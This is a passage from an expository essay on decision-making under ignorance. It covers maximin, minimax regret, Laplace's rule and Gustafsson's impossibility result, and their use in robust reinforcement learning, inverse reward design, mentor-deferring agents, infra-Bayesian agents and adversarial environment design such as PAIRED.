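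Gustafsson argues that the theorem is not a disguised argument for Laplace's rule, because symmetry does not assume equal probabilities. Maximin, minimax regret and Hurwicz's rule satisfy symmetry too, and although they agree with Laplace's rule about a simple swap, they disagree with it about many other choices.

Another way out is to treat *o*1 and *o*2 as unranked rather than tied. An agent could prefer one act to another only when the first dominates the second, and leave every other pair unranked. This rule meets all the other conditions and a weaker form of symmetry, on which neither of two swapped acts is better. Gustafsson doubts that leaving swapped acts unranked is rational, since every advantage of one is matched by an equal advantage of the other. The rule also gives little guidance, since the farmer can rule out only leaving the field bare and the patient can rule out nothing.

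### Is Laplace's rule any worse?

The standard complaint against Laplace's rule is that its recommendation depends on how the states are divided. Suppose one act yields (8, 2) and another yields (1, 7). With two equally likely states, their averages are 5 and 4, so the rule picks the first act. If the second state is split into two, the payoffs become (8, 2, 2) and (1, 7, 7), the averages become 4 and 5, and the rule picks the second act. Binmore treated this as fatal to the rule in a 2009 book. If we know nothing about the states, he asked, why should we accept that two copies of one state are two equally probable states? Maskin wrote of invariance to such splitting that "more than any other property, it captures the idea of complete ignorance".

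Gustafsson answers that any rule that respects the other four conditions also depends on how the states are divided, so nobody can reject Laplace's rule on this ground and adopt leximin. A supporter of maximin or Hurwicz's rule can still make the complaint, but only by accepting that a dominated act may be as good as the act that dominates it. Binmore's own list of indispensable conditions was consistent because its only dominance condition was the weak one, but that condition allows the farmer to leave the field bare.

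The theorem doesn't make Laplace's rule any less arbitrary, though, because the rule's supporters still need a reason to prefer one division of the states to another. They can't avoid this problem by giving equal probability to each possible outcome instead of each state. The possible outcomes of both *o*1 and *o*3 are 1 and 2, so both acts would average 1.5, and the rule would violate strong dominance.

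Gustafsson considers treating two states as different only if some possible act would have different outcomes in them. Outcomes count as different here unless rationality requires indifference between them. The test has to cover all possible acts, because otherwise the division into states would depend on which acts are available. But then almost every division passes. The farmer could bet on whether a flood will come at the weekend, so weekday floods and weekend floods count as two states even if nobody offers the bet. Gustafsson acknowledges that the number of states would probably become very large.

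Schwarz argues that the results would also be terrible. Suppose you have seen 1,000 ravens, all black, and can choose between £1 if the next raven is black and £1 if it isn't. There are many more ways for a raven to be some other colour than to be black, and a bet could depend on any of them. If they all count as equally likely states, you should bet against black. Schwarz adds that the number of states is probably infinite, in which case it isn't clear that the rule gives any answer.

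He prefers the philosopher Roger White's proposal that two states get equal probability only if the evidence is neutral between them. This makes Laplace's rule much more plausible, because the probabilities now depend on the evidence rather than on the number of states. The evidence about ravens isn't neutral, so you may bet on black. A patient who knows that one gene variant is rare and the other common may likewise choose drug D. But Schwarz points out that White's proposal is no longer a rule for deciding under ignorance, because it tells the agent to form degrees of belief and then act on them.

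### Which condition to give up

Some philosophers reject one of the five conditions for reasons unrelated to ignorance. Schwarz mentions Lara Buchak's argument that people who dislike risk needn't satisfy strong dominance, and Amartya Sen's argument that polite people needn't satisfy menu independence. A polite guest might leave the last slice of cake but take a slice if there were two.

Schwarz strengthens the challenge by imagining an agent who cares only about how much pleasure comes next, not about risk or politeness. This agent has no obvious excuse for breaking any of the conditions, and the proof still applies to the agent's choices. Schwarz takes this as support for his view that there is no good way to decide without probabilities. He admits that the theorem doesn't prove this, since it isn't obvious that giving up invariance, for instance, always leads to terrible choices.

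Nehring's reason for accepting menu dependence still holds against this stronger challenge, because his reason doesn't depend on the agent's tastes. His theory treats each state as a party to a bargain, like the farmer's advisers, and which bargain is fair depends on the menu even if the agent cares only about pleasure.

His example has two acts, with payoffs of (0.90, 0) and (0, 0.10), and the agent may randomize between them. The rules recommend very different mixtures:

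| Rule | Chance of the first act | Average payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Leximin | 10% | (0.09, 0.09) |
| Minimax regret | 90% | (0.81, 0.01) |
| Nehring's rule | 50% | (0.45, 0.05) |

Leximin makes the two payoffs equal, which gives the first state's party a tenth of its best payoff and the second state's party nine tenths. Minimax regret makes the two losses equal, at 0.09 each, and so reverses those shares. Nehring's rule gives each party half of its best payoff. Splitting the second state doesn't change the result under Nehring's rule, because two parties who want the same thing would also each get half of their best payoff.

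A critic could object that both payoffs go to the same person, for whom 0.90 is nine times as good as 0.10. Laplace's rule takes this into account and selects the first act outright. Nehring's side can reply that the size of a prize matters only together with its probability. If the first state has a 10% chance, the two acts have the same expected utility, and an agent with no idea of the chances can't say whether the true probability is higher or lower. This is a good defence under complete ignorance, but it implies that the mixture should stay at 50% even if the first prize rises to 900,000, which an agent could accept only if it knew almost nothing about the chances.

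Like minimax regret, the bargain can be manipulated by changing the available options, and it can't help the patient. It treats the two variants symmetrically, so the fair bargain is to choose between drugs D and E by tossing a coin, which would kill about a quarter of all patients. To do better, the patient would have to give the common variant more weight, and the only reason to do so is its higher probability.

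### Possibilities nobody has thought of

So far we have assumed that the agent has a complete list of states. Recent work considers agents who suspect that their list leaves something out, a condition known as unawareness. This raises the question of whether different rules would look better in this setting, or whether the impossibility would disappear.

The forum post *A simple impossibility result about rational decisionmaking under unawareness* presents a new impossibility result. It represents the agent's view as a set of probability distributions, assumes that the agent may randomize, and imposes three principles. First, the choice depends only on the possible consequences of the acts. Second, swapping the consequences of two acts swaps the probabilities of choosing them. Third, an agent who can either decide in its usual way or hand the decision to someone who decides differently does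 not hand it over.

Suppose that either act A makes an event certain and act B prevents it, or the reverse, and the agent has no probability for either possibility. Swapping the acts leaves the agent's view unchanged, so the agent has to choose A half the time. The event then has a 50% chance under both possibilities, written (50, 50). The agent could instead hand the decision to a stranger, who chooses A three quarters of the time, which would give (75, 25). By the third principle, the agent keeps the decision and so chooses (50, 50) over (75, 25).

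Next, suppose the choice between A and B takes place only if a coin lands heads. If it lands tails, the event happens under the first possibility and not under the second. Averaged over the toss, the agent's usual behaviour now gives (75, 25), while a stranger who always chooses B gives (50, 50). By the third principle, the agent should again keep the decision, which this time means choosing (75, 25) over (50, 50). But by the first principle, the choice should depend only on those numbers, so the agent can't satisfy all three principles.

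This affects rules that the theorem about payoff tables doesn't cover. If the event is a good one, maximin expected utility always selects (50, 50), so before the coin toss its follower would rather hand the decision to the stranger. An agent who gave the two possibilities equal probability would avoid the conflict, because every option would give the event a 50% chance. But the third principle is questionable. Before the toss, always choosing B offsets what happens on tails, and after heads nothing is left to offset, so an agent might sensibly want to act differently at the two times. The post acknowledges that the principle may need a different definition, or that it may make no sense to lack a probability for something that is either true or false. Its result is about sets of probabilities and doesn't depend on anything being missing from the list.

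In *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, Dominitz and Manski (2026) address the incomplete list of states. They give each state a degree of membership between 0 and 1, measuring how far it belongs on the list. Unlike probabilities, these degrees needn't add up to 1. Dominitz and Manski also include a residual state for anything unlisted. They propose three conditions for a reasonable rule: it must respect weak dominance, ignore states with a membership of 0, and, if it selects the act that would be best in some state, still select that act when the state's membership rises.

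Minimax regret always meets these conditions if the agent multiplies each regret by the state's membership, but maximin often fails them if the agent multiplies each payoff by it. In the drug example, adding 110 to every payoff makes death worth 10 and recovery 160. If the rare variant has a membership of 0.01 and the other states have a membership of 1, the worst weighted payoff is 0.1 for drug D and 1.6 for drug E, so maximin selects E. This happens because multiplying a positive payoff by a small number makes an almost excluded state look worse. The largest weighted regrets are 1.5 for D and 150 for E, so minimax regret selects D.

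This gives the patient an answer only if membership expresses how common each variant is, which would amount to using probabilities. Dominitz and Manski insist that membership isn't likelihood. Doctors know that both variants exist, so both belong fully on the list, and with equal memberships the drugs tie again.

The residual state is more useful to the farmer. Dominitz and Manski propose limiting how good or bad the outcomes in that state could be, instead of assigning it a probability. Suppose the farmer assumes that the payoffs of any two acts differ by at most 20 in any unlisted state. No act's regret there can exceed 20, so minimax regret still selects melons, whose largest regret is 30. If the limit is 90 or more and the unlisted state has full membership, every act's largest regret equals the limit, so melons, potatoes and the bare field all tie. Gustafsson's theorem holds either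 way, because adding a residual state in which all the acts do equally well doesn't affect any step of his proof.

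## Artificial agents that plan for the worst case

The farmer and the patient each make a single choice, but a delivery robot makes thousands, and each one affects which choices it will have later. Its designers have to decide in advance how it should treat dangers whose probabilities nobody knows. Many designers have chosen some form of maximin, which can lead to both kinds of paralysis, by ties and by inaction.

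### Robust planning

Engineers usually describe such an agent's task as a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in some situation, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new situation, with probabilities that depend only on the current situation and the action. Researchers call these situations "states", although the agent can influence them, unlike the states in a payoff table. A policy specifies an action for every situation. A whole policy corresponds to one row of a payoff table, and each possible set of transition probabilities to a column.

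In a robust Markov decision process, the agent knows only that the transition probabilities lie in an uncertainty set. *Robust Successor Features* (2026) defines the goal as finding the policy with the highest expected total reward under the least favourable probabilities in the set. This is maximin expected utility applied to policies. Later rewards count for less because the agent multiplies them by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, for each step of delay.

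The robust Bellman equation breaks this problem into single steps. Let *V*(*s*) be the highest expected total that the agent can guarantee from situation *s*, let *r*(*s*, *a*) be the immediate reward for action *a*, and let *C*(*s*, *a*) be the set of possible distributions over the next situation, *s*′. Then

*V*(*s*) = max over *a* of [ *r*(*s*, *a*) + γ × min over *p* in *C*(*s*, *a*) of ( sum over *s*′ of *p*(*s*′) × *V*(*s*′) ) ].

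Assuming the least favourable probabilities, the agent values each action at its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows, and takes the action with the highest value. The ordinary equation uses one known distribution instead of taking the minimum over possible distributions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls the robust version a drop-in replacement, so existing learning algorithms can adopt it with few changes. One algorithm in the software library *RobustRLlib* (2026) learns from recorded data and allows the transition probabilities to lie within a fixed distance of those observed in the data.

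Suppose a robot can wait, which is worth 0, or act, which is worth 10 unless it ends in a catastrophe worth −100. The robot knows only an upper limit on the chance of catastrophe.

| Limit if it acts | Limit if it waits | Worst-case value of acting | Worst-case value of waiting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 4.5 | 0 | act |
| 0.2 | 0 | −12 | 0 | wait |
| 1 | 1 | −100 | −100 | tie |

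The robot acts if the first limit is below 1/11, or about 9%. If every useful action has a higher limit and the designers assume that waiting is perfectly safe, the robot never acts. If they allow that a catastrophe could also happen while it waits, and can't put a limit on either chance, acting and waiting tie.

Planning over many steps can make the robot more cautious than its designers intended, because the equation above uses the least favourable probabilities separately at each step. Suppose the robot has to take ten steps to earn its 10, and the designers know that only one step carries a catastrophe risk, of up to 5%, but not which one. Ignoring discounting, the journey's worst-case value is 4.5. But if each step has its own uncertainty set with a 5% limit, the planner allows for that risk at all ten. The chance of catastrophe could then be about 40%, the worst-case value falls to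 about −34, and the robot stays where it is. An uncertainty set that links the steps would avoid this, but planning with such sets is intractable in general, so planners have to rely on approximations.

The sets can also be so wide that the agent follows ordinary maximin. *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (2026) studies sets that contain every distribution within a Kullback–Leibler divergence of δ from an estimated one. Once δ reaches log(1/*p*), where *p* is the smallest positive probability in the estimates, the least favourable distribution puts all its probability on the worst next situation. The estimated probabilities then make no difference to the choice.

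The estimated risk of death is one in a million for drug D and one half for drug E. When δ is 1, D's risk could be as high as about 9.5%, for a score of about 36, while E's could be 100%, for a score of −100, so the agent would choose D. When δ is 14, death could be certain on either drug, so both score −100. A designer who widens the set as a precaution can therefore make the agent score a safe drug and a dangerous one equally.

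The shape of the set matters as well as its size. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares "box" sets, which give each action its own range of values, with sets that restrict which values can occur together. The difference affects randomized choices. In the patient's table, a coin toss between the drugs has a worst-case average of −25, because no state makes both drugs fatal. A box would include the impossible combination in which both are fatal, so the toss's worst-case average would be −100. The paper tests the shapes on a machine-replacement problem and reports that more structured sets let an agent stay cautious where it has little data without becoming too pessimistic elsewhere.

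Such caution can be useful when the agent has a safe way to do its job. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, simulated walking robots that trained against an adversary adopted gaits with a lower centre of gravity, and policies trained this way transferred to physical robots more reliably. *Robust Successor Features* nevertheless describes worst-case analysis as overly pessimistic because such analysis treats the environment as an opponent. It recommends averaging over the models in the set instead, which requires a weight for each model and so no longer avoids assigning probabilities to the models.

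### Learning from the worst outcome

Robots that learn by trial and error often use Q-learning, which keeps an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of how good each action is in each situation and revises it with experience. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, trace the worst-case version to a 1994 paper by Matthias Heger. It values an action by the worst situation that could follow, however unlikely:

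*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*s*, *a*) + γ × min over possible *s*′ of [ max over *a*′ of *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) ].

This is maximin applied at every step. A robot that uses it would rank the two drugs equally, and would refuse to cross a street if staying put were perfectly safe. In experiments published in 2003, Chris Gaskett found that such extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

Steven LaValle's *Concerns Regarding the Nondeterministic Model*, a section of his textbook on planning, explains how worst-case reasoning can also make a robot ignore its sensors. A sonar measures the distance to a wall by timing an echo, but occasionally it misses the echo and reports an infinite distance. If the robot's model allows for such errors, any reading might be badly wrong, and the robot can conclude that the sonar is useless. If the designers leave the large errors out of the model, the robot can use the sonar,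 but its performance is no longer guaranteed because those errors can still happen. A probabilistic model could include the large errors and give them a very low probability.

Gaskett proposed a milder rule. It assumes that at each future step the agent will take its worst action with some probability *w*, and its best action otherwise. The next situation is then worth

(1 − *w*) × (value of the best action there) + *w* × (value of the worst action there).

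This is Hurwicz's formula with an optimism weight of 1 − *w*, except that the extremes come from the agent's own later actions rather than from nature. The formula can keep a robot away from places where a slip would be disastrous. On a cliff path, the robot's next action could be worth 50 if it walks on or −100 if it steps off the edge, while on an inland path its actions are worth from 30 to 40. If *w* is 0.1, the cliff path scores 35 and the inland path 39, so the robot walks inland.

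The formula fails when a ruinous action is available everywhere. If the robot could also wreck itself on the inland path by driving into a tree, that path's score would drop to 26 and the robot would take the cliff path. The worst action would then be worth −100 on both paths, so only the best action on each path would affect the choice, whatever the weight. Hurwicz's rule led the farmer to plant lettuce for the same reason.

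Leximin rarely helps a learning agent, because it differs from maximin only when the worst values are equal, and values estimated from noisy data are rarely exactly equal. If the estimated worst values are −100.00 for one policy and −99.98 for another, an agent using leximin chooses the second, although more data could reverse the order.

Howard (2025), in *The Irrational Machine*, describes how near-ties could affect a robot that revises its plan at every step. If two corridors to its goal are equally long, a rounding error or a tiny change in a learned cost can alter which one looks shorter. The robot may turn towards one corridor, then the other, and never reach its goal. Howard suggests making the robot commit to a plan for a short time, or switch only if the new plan is better by some margin. Either would stop the back-and-forth, but the robot's choice would depend partly on which plan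 it considered first.

### When the reward is uncertain

So far the robot has had the right goal, but designers can also specify a reward that leaves out something they care about. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) proposed that a robot treat the reward it receives as evidence of what the designer wanted, given the environment the designer had in mind. In one experiment, the designer wrote a reward for a map of dirt and grass, and the robot then had to cross a map in which 5% of the ground was lava. A robot that took the reward literally often walked into the lava. A robot using the paper's method inferred a range of rewards that the designer might have meant, some of which penalized lava heavily, and chose the route with the best worst case across those rewards. It reliably avoided the lava in the simpler versions of the task.

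The paper acknowledges that the robot would avoid a pot of gold for the same reason. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* raises a similar objection to robots that do not cross an unfamiliar patch of red flooring because it might be lava.

A more basic difficulty is that the worst case over several candidate rewards has no meaning until the designer fixes a common zero. Consider a robot that can go or stay:

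| | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Stay | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Adding the same number to every value under candidate 2 doesn't change which option is best under that candidate, but it can change which option maximin selects. If the designer adds 10, going has a worst case of 5 and staying has a worst case of 0, so maximin selects going. If the designer subtracts 10, the worst cases are −10 for going and −8 for staying, so maximin selects staying. Maximin violated Milnor's condition of bonus invariance in the same way, but the payoffs there had a fixed meaning, whereas the zero here is only a convention.

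*Inverse Reward Design* points out that if an option's value is set to 0 under every candidate reward function, the robot will choose that option unless another is better under all of them. If staying is set to 0, going is worth 5 under one candidate and −2 under the other, so the robot stays. If going is set to 0 instead, staying is worth −5 or 2, so the robot goes.

The paper considers three baselines. The first deliberately produces paralysis by inaction. It sets the value of the robot's starting position to 0, so a robot that is very unsure of the reward tries to stay where it is. The second uses the typical behaviour that the designer's reward produced in training, so an uncertain robot falls back on that behaviour. The third compares each route with the other routes available. The second baseline worked best in a preliminary test, probably because the new maps usually contained a route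 like those in training. It helps less when every route is unfamiliar.

*Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses a related ambiguity, which is that many different rewards favour exactly the same behaviour. For instance, two rewards may differ only because one gives a bonus for entering a room and takes it back on leaving. In one common method, an adversary searches for the worst reward within some range while the agent trains to do well under it. The adversary can waste search steps moving between equivalent rewards. The paper's method first converts all the rewards to a standard form, and in small grid worlds it produced policies with higher worst-case returns than policies trained in the usual way.

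Minimax regret doesn't require the candidate rewards to share a zero point, because it compares each policy with the best one under the same candidate. In the table, the largest regret is 2 for going and 5 for staying, so the robot goes, and adding a constant to every value under a candidate doesn't change this. The candidates do have to share a unit, however, because multiplying every value under candidate 2 by 10 raises the regret of going to 20, so the robot stays, even though the policies rank the same under that candidate as before.

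If nothing limits the size of rewards, minimax regret can tie every policy. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, study agents that infer a reward from an expert's behaviour and then use it in a new environment. In one example, the expert always takes the first of three actions. In the new environment, another action leads to a place that the expert could not have reached. The expert's behaviour doesn't limit the reward there, so an agent that keeps taking the first action could have unlimited regret. It doesn't limit the reward for the first action either, so every other policy could also have unlimited regret.

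Restricting rewards to between −1 and 1 makes the regrets finite, but Lazzati and Metelli object that nobody knows how this restriction biases the choice. They also consider the worst-case approach potentially too conservative and generally hard to compute, and they prefer to average over the possible rewards. Averaging faces the same difficulty that Laplace's rule had with dividing up the states. Treating all rewards between −1 and 1 as equally likely makes some policies more likely than others to be best. In an example with four policies, one is best under only about a sixth of the rewards when the agent hardly discounts the future. Lazzati and Metelli therefore choose weights that favour no policy in advance.

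### Regret over a sequence of choices

Menu dependence causes a further problem for an agent that acts over time, because its own earlier actions remove options from the menu. Halpern and Leung (2016), in *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*, illustrate it with a student who has an exam in two days. She can study on both days, play on the first day and study on the second, or play on both. These numbers fit their conditions:

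| Plan | Hard exam | Easy exam | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study, study | 25 | 0 | 20 |
| Play, study | 10 | 10 | 15 |
| Play, play | 5 | 20 | 20 |

Minimax regret selects the second plan, so she plays on the first day. On the second day, she can no longer study on both days. If she leaves that plan out of the comparison, the best available payoffs are 10 for a hard exam and 20 for an easy one. Her largest regret is then 10 if she studies and 5 if she plays, so she plays again. She has abandoned her plan for one she had ranked lower, although she has learned nothing new about the exam.

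If she still measures regret against the plan she has given up, the figures stay at 15 and 20, and she studies. Halpern and Leung prove that if an agent learns nothing along the way and keeps its forgone options in the comparison, it never abandons a plan that it considered best at the start.

An agent that ignores the options it has passed up can't always keep to its plans, though some decision theorists think it is irrational to care about options that no longer exist. Halpern and Leung describe two problems that are identical after the first move and differ only in what the agent passed up. In both, the remaining options yield (1, 2) and (2.1, 1). The agent's original plan was to take (2.1, 1) if the forgone option was (3, 0), and (1, 2) if it was (0, 3). An agent that looks only at the remaining options has to make the same choice in both problems, so it breaks its plan in one of them.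 Remembering forgone options is easier for a program than for a student, though a robot that has made thousands of choices would have an enormous number to remember.

An agent that learns as it goes can abandon its plan even if it keeps measuring regret against the full menu of options. Halpern and Leung show that, to prevent this, its beliefs must also meet a condition that lets it calculate its overall regret from its regret after each thing it might learn. A similar condition, called rectangularity, keeps followers of maximin expected utility from abandoning their plans. Robust planners get the same consistency by assuming the worst separately at each step, which is also why the robot overestimated the danger of its ten-step journey.

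Halpern and Leung also have a remedy for sets of probabilities that never narrow. Suppose an agent thinks a coin's chance of heads could be anything from 0.1 to 0.9, then sees 80 heads in 100 tosses. Updating each possible chance separately rules none of them out. Halpern and Leung give each distribution a weight, multiply its expected regret by that weight, and lower the weights of distributions that fit the evidence poorly. After these tosses, a chance of 0.5 has only about four billionths of the weight of a chance of 0.8. The agent can therefore learn, but only because the weights behave much like probabilities assigned to the distributions.

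### Asking a mentor

Cohen and Hutter's agent has someone to ask, unlike the farmer and the patient. It starts with a large collection of world-models, which are hypotheses about how the world responds to its actions. It assigns each model a probability and updates these probabilities in the usual way. Before acting, it keeps models in order of probability, starting with the most probable, until their total probability exceeds a threshold β, and discards the rest. It then finds the policy with the best worst case across the models it has kept.

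Rewards range from 0 to 1, so the worst possible value is 0. Suppose three models have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and an action is worth 0.8, 0.5 and 0 under them. If β is 0.85, the agent keeps the first two models and values the action at 0.5. If β is 0.95, it keeps all three and values the action at 0. When every action has a value of 0, ordinary maximin would produce a tie, but Cohen and Hutter's agent lets a mentor choose. The mentor can be a person or a policy that the designers know to be safe.

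The agent also defers when the mentor might do much better. It draws a world-model and a model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities, and asks for help if the mentor's value under those models exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability that it asks for help falls towards zero.

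Their main safety result concerns events that have never happened before. For any event in a broad class, the designers can make the probability that the agent is the first to cause it as small as they like by raising β towards 1. The proof uses a world-model that matches the real world until the event happens and then gives a reward of 0 forever. No observation made before the event can count against this model, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent never discards it. Causing the event then has a worst-case value of 0, so the agent either prefers another action or calls the mentor. The designers don't need to describe the event or even foresee it.

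The agent can run only with very simple collections of models, and the guarantee about its performance holds only in the long run, with no date by which it must catch up with its mentor. Cohen and Hutter also assume that the real rewards never fall below some positive amount, which ensures that the agent meets a complete tie only finitely many times. Most importantly, the mentor must know what to do. A doctor who knows how rare D's fatal variant is can choose for the patient, but one who knows as little as she does faces the same tie.

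Later work extends the idea. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) shows that an agent can be guaranteed high rewards in environments where some mistakes are permanent, provided that it can consult a mentor. Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, removes the mentor and lets the agent abstain instead. The agent experiments only when an input is similar enough to familiar ones that a mistake can't be catastrophic. Plaut proves that when every input is far from anything familiar, there is no safe way to explore, and no algorithm can make its average regret shrink to zero. Abstaining also has to be safe, but leaving the field bare would not protect the farmer from a flood.

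### Worst cases within a hypothesis

Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Alexander Appel and Vanessa Kosoy helped develop, restricts the worst case in a different way. It lets a hypothesis describe part of the world and leave the rest open. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) gives the example of a household robot that can predict fairly well how objects will move but can give only a range of possibilities for how people will behave. The agent assumes the worst about whatever a hypothesis leaves open. If it has probabilities for the hypotheses themselves, it uses those to average across them.

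The drugs show why this can prevent a tie. Suppose the patient gives a probability of 0.9 to her doctors' original ranges, under which D's lowest expected utility is 48.5 and E's is −40. She gives the remaining 0.1 to the hypothesis that anything could happen, under which both drugs score −100. Averaging gives D about 34 and E −46, so she takes D. The second hypothesis lowers both scores by the same 10 points, so the difference between them depends only on the original ranges. If she had instead put everything that either hypothesis allows into one set, both drugs would have scored −100 and tied.

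Appel and Kosoy show that an agent can also learn without assigning probabilities to its hypotheses. Let *f*(*a*) be the lowest expected reward that a hypothesis allows for action *a*. They measure the agent's regret over *T* rounds as

*T* × [ max over *a* of *f*(*a*) ] − (the agent's expected total reward).

The agent is therefore compared with the best guarantee that the hypothesis offers, not with the best result possible in hindsight. Several hypotheses can be true at once. "Anything could happen" is always true but guarantees nothing, and "D kills at most 1% of patients" may also be true and guarantees a good deal. An agent with low regret under every true hypothesis must do about as well, on average, as the strongest of these guarantees, and it can do better when the environment isn't hostile.

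Appel and Kosoy prove that, for a class of robust Markov decision processes, their algorithm keeps regret from growing faster than roughly the square root of the number of episodes, so the average regret per episode shrinks towards zero. The algorithm isn't computationally efficient. The result also assumes that the agent can try again, so it doesn't cover a patient who learns from taking the wrong drug but has no second chance to choose.

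*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents the first working agent of this kind for simple problems in which the agent repeatedly chooses between two "arms", like those of slot machines. In one test, the first arm pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown mechanism chooses new probabilities each round. The agent always picks the second arm, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4, and would keep picking it even if the first paid more for a long time. Aryal and colleagues defend this by arguing that an adversary could be making the first arm look attractive, but if there is no adversary, the agent is ignoring useful evidence.

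A second experiment measured how much reward an agent gives up by being this cautious. One arm gave a reward of 1 with a probability of 0.7 and the other with a probability of 0.3, and the agent didn't know which was which. In risky worlds, but not in safe ones, the 0.7 arm also occasionally lost the agent 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent didn't assign a probability to being in a risky world and planned for the worse case. Aryal and colleagues compared it with Bayesian agents that did assign one and always chose the arm with the higher expected reward.

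| Share of worlds that were risky | Agent | Median total regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

In mostly risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent did far better than a Bayesian agent with a badly mistaken expectation, and exactly as well as one with an accurate expectation. In mostly safe worlds, its median regret was about a hundred times that of the Bayesian agent. The figures imply that it took the worse arm in about 99 rounds out of 100. Once it learned which arm gave the higher reward, it avoided that arm, because in a risky world that arm would be the trap.

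The Bayesian agent's failure depended on an extreme mistake. The regrets fit a 1% chance of catastrophe each time an agent pulls the trapped arm, for an average loss of 10 per pull. Apart from that risk, the trapped arm pays only 0.4 more per round, so a Bayesian agent that gave risky worlds any probability above about 4% would also have avoided it. Going by the medians, the infra-Bayesian agent beats the Bayesian agent that gives risky worlds a 1% probability only if more than about 6% of worlds are risky. A designer choosing between them would therefore need to know at least roughly how likely risky worlds are, and the infra-Bayesian agent was meant to work without that probability.

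## Artificial agents trained on the hardest environments

Designers who don't know how dangerous the world will be also have to choose which situations to train an agent in. A warehouse robot can practise in a simulator that piles boxes in any arrangement, but nobody knows how often each arrangement will occur in the warehouse. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) proposed having a program choose the training situations, an approach they call unsupervised environment design.

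The designers leave some features of a simulator open, such as the positions of the walls in a maze. Each way of filling in these features is a level. A program called the adversary picks levels, the agent trains on them, and the adversary then picks new ones based on the agent's current behaviour. In a payoff table, the rows are the agent's policies, the columns are the levels, and each entry is the policy's expected total reward on that level.

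Dennis and colleagues point out that common ways of picking levels correspond to rules for deciding under ignorance:

| How the program picks levels | Decision rule |
|---|---|
| At random | Laplace's rule |
| To minimize the agent's reward | maximin |
| To maximize the agent's regret | minimax regret |

An adversary would also train the agent by Hurwicz's rule if, with probability λ, it picked the level where the agent does best, and otherwise picked the level where the agent does worst. Dennis and colleagues prove that almost any ranking of policies corresponds to some way of picking levels. The main requirement is that if one policy's worst result is better than another's best, the first never ranks below the second.

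The faults of each rule then appear in training. If a program places blocks on a grid at random, they rarely form walls, so the agent seldom meets anything like a real maze. Scattering whole corridors instead of single blocks would produce a very different agent, much as Laplace's rule gives different advice when someone divides the states differently.

### Mazes with no way to the goal

An adversary can easily minimize reward in a maze by walling off the goal. Every policy then scores zero, just as every crop fails in a flood. Reinforcement learning makes better-rewarded behaviour more likely, so an agent that earns the same whatever it does has nothing to learn from. The farmer's tie still left a choice between sensible crops, whereas an untrained agent that faces only ties keeps behaving more or less at random.

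Dennis and colleagues trained a simulated hopping robot against an adversary that could push on its joints. Over 300 rounds of training, the adversary's strength rose from a tenth of the robot's to equal to it. At full strength, the reward-minimizing adversary made the task impossible, and the robot's reward stayed at zero for the rest of training.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, measured the effect in a game where a mouse looks for cheese in a maze. The mouse couldn't reach the cheese in about 18% of levels when a program placed the walls at random and the cheese in a corner. Among the levels collected by a reward-minimizing adversary, it couldn't reach the cheese in around 80% for most of the training mixtures they tried. The agents trained this way did badly even on ordinary levels.

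Designers could ban impossible levels, but in a complex simulator it is often too hard to tell which levels are impossible. They could also limit the adversary's strength, as in the early rounds of the hopping experiment, but they would have to find the right limit by trial and error.

### A second agent as the standard

A regret-maximizing adversary gains nothing from an impossible maze, because even the best policy scores zero there. The difficulty is that calculating regret requires the best possible score on each level, and designers who already had a policy that achieved it wouldn't need to train one. Dennis and colleagues estimate the best score by training a second agent. Their method is called PAIRED, for Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design. The protagonist is the agent that the designers want to use, and the antagonist is there for comparison. Each round has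 four steps:

1. The adversary builds a level.
2. Both agents attempt it several times.
3. The program estimates regret as the antagonist's best score minus the protagonist's average score.
4. The adversary and the antagonist learn to widen this gap, and the protagonist learns to narrow it.

The gap is zero if a level is impossible, because both agents score zero, and it is small if both solve the level easily. The adversary does best with a level that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't. If agents score higher for finishing quickly, the easiest such level gives the widest gap, because the antagonist finishes it soonest. Once the protagonist masters that level, the adversary has to find a slightly harder one, so the training gets harder roughly as fast as the protagonist learns.

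Dennis and colleagues prove that the protagonist ends up with a minimax-regret policy if training reaches an equilibrium in which the adversary and the antagonist jointly play a best response to the protagonist, though training may never reach one. If the adversary and the antagonist don't coordinate, an equilibrium guarantees only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist on every level, which is a weak guarantee if the antagonist performs poorly.

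They tested the method in mazes on a 13-by-13 grid with up to 50 blocks, where the agent could see only a 5-by-5 patch. The agents then attempted layouts that a person had designed and that they had never met in training. Each method had five training runs, with ten attempts per run at each layout. These are the success rates on two of the hardest layouts:

| Layout | PAIRED | Reward-minimizing adversary | Random levels |
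|---|---|---|---|
| Labyrinth | 40% | 10% | 0% |
| Maze | 18% | 0% | 0% |

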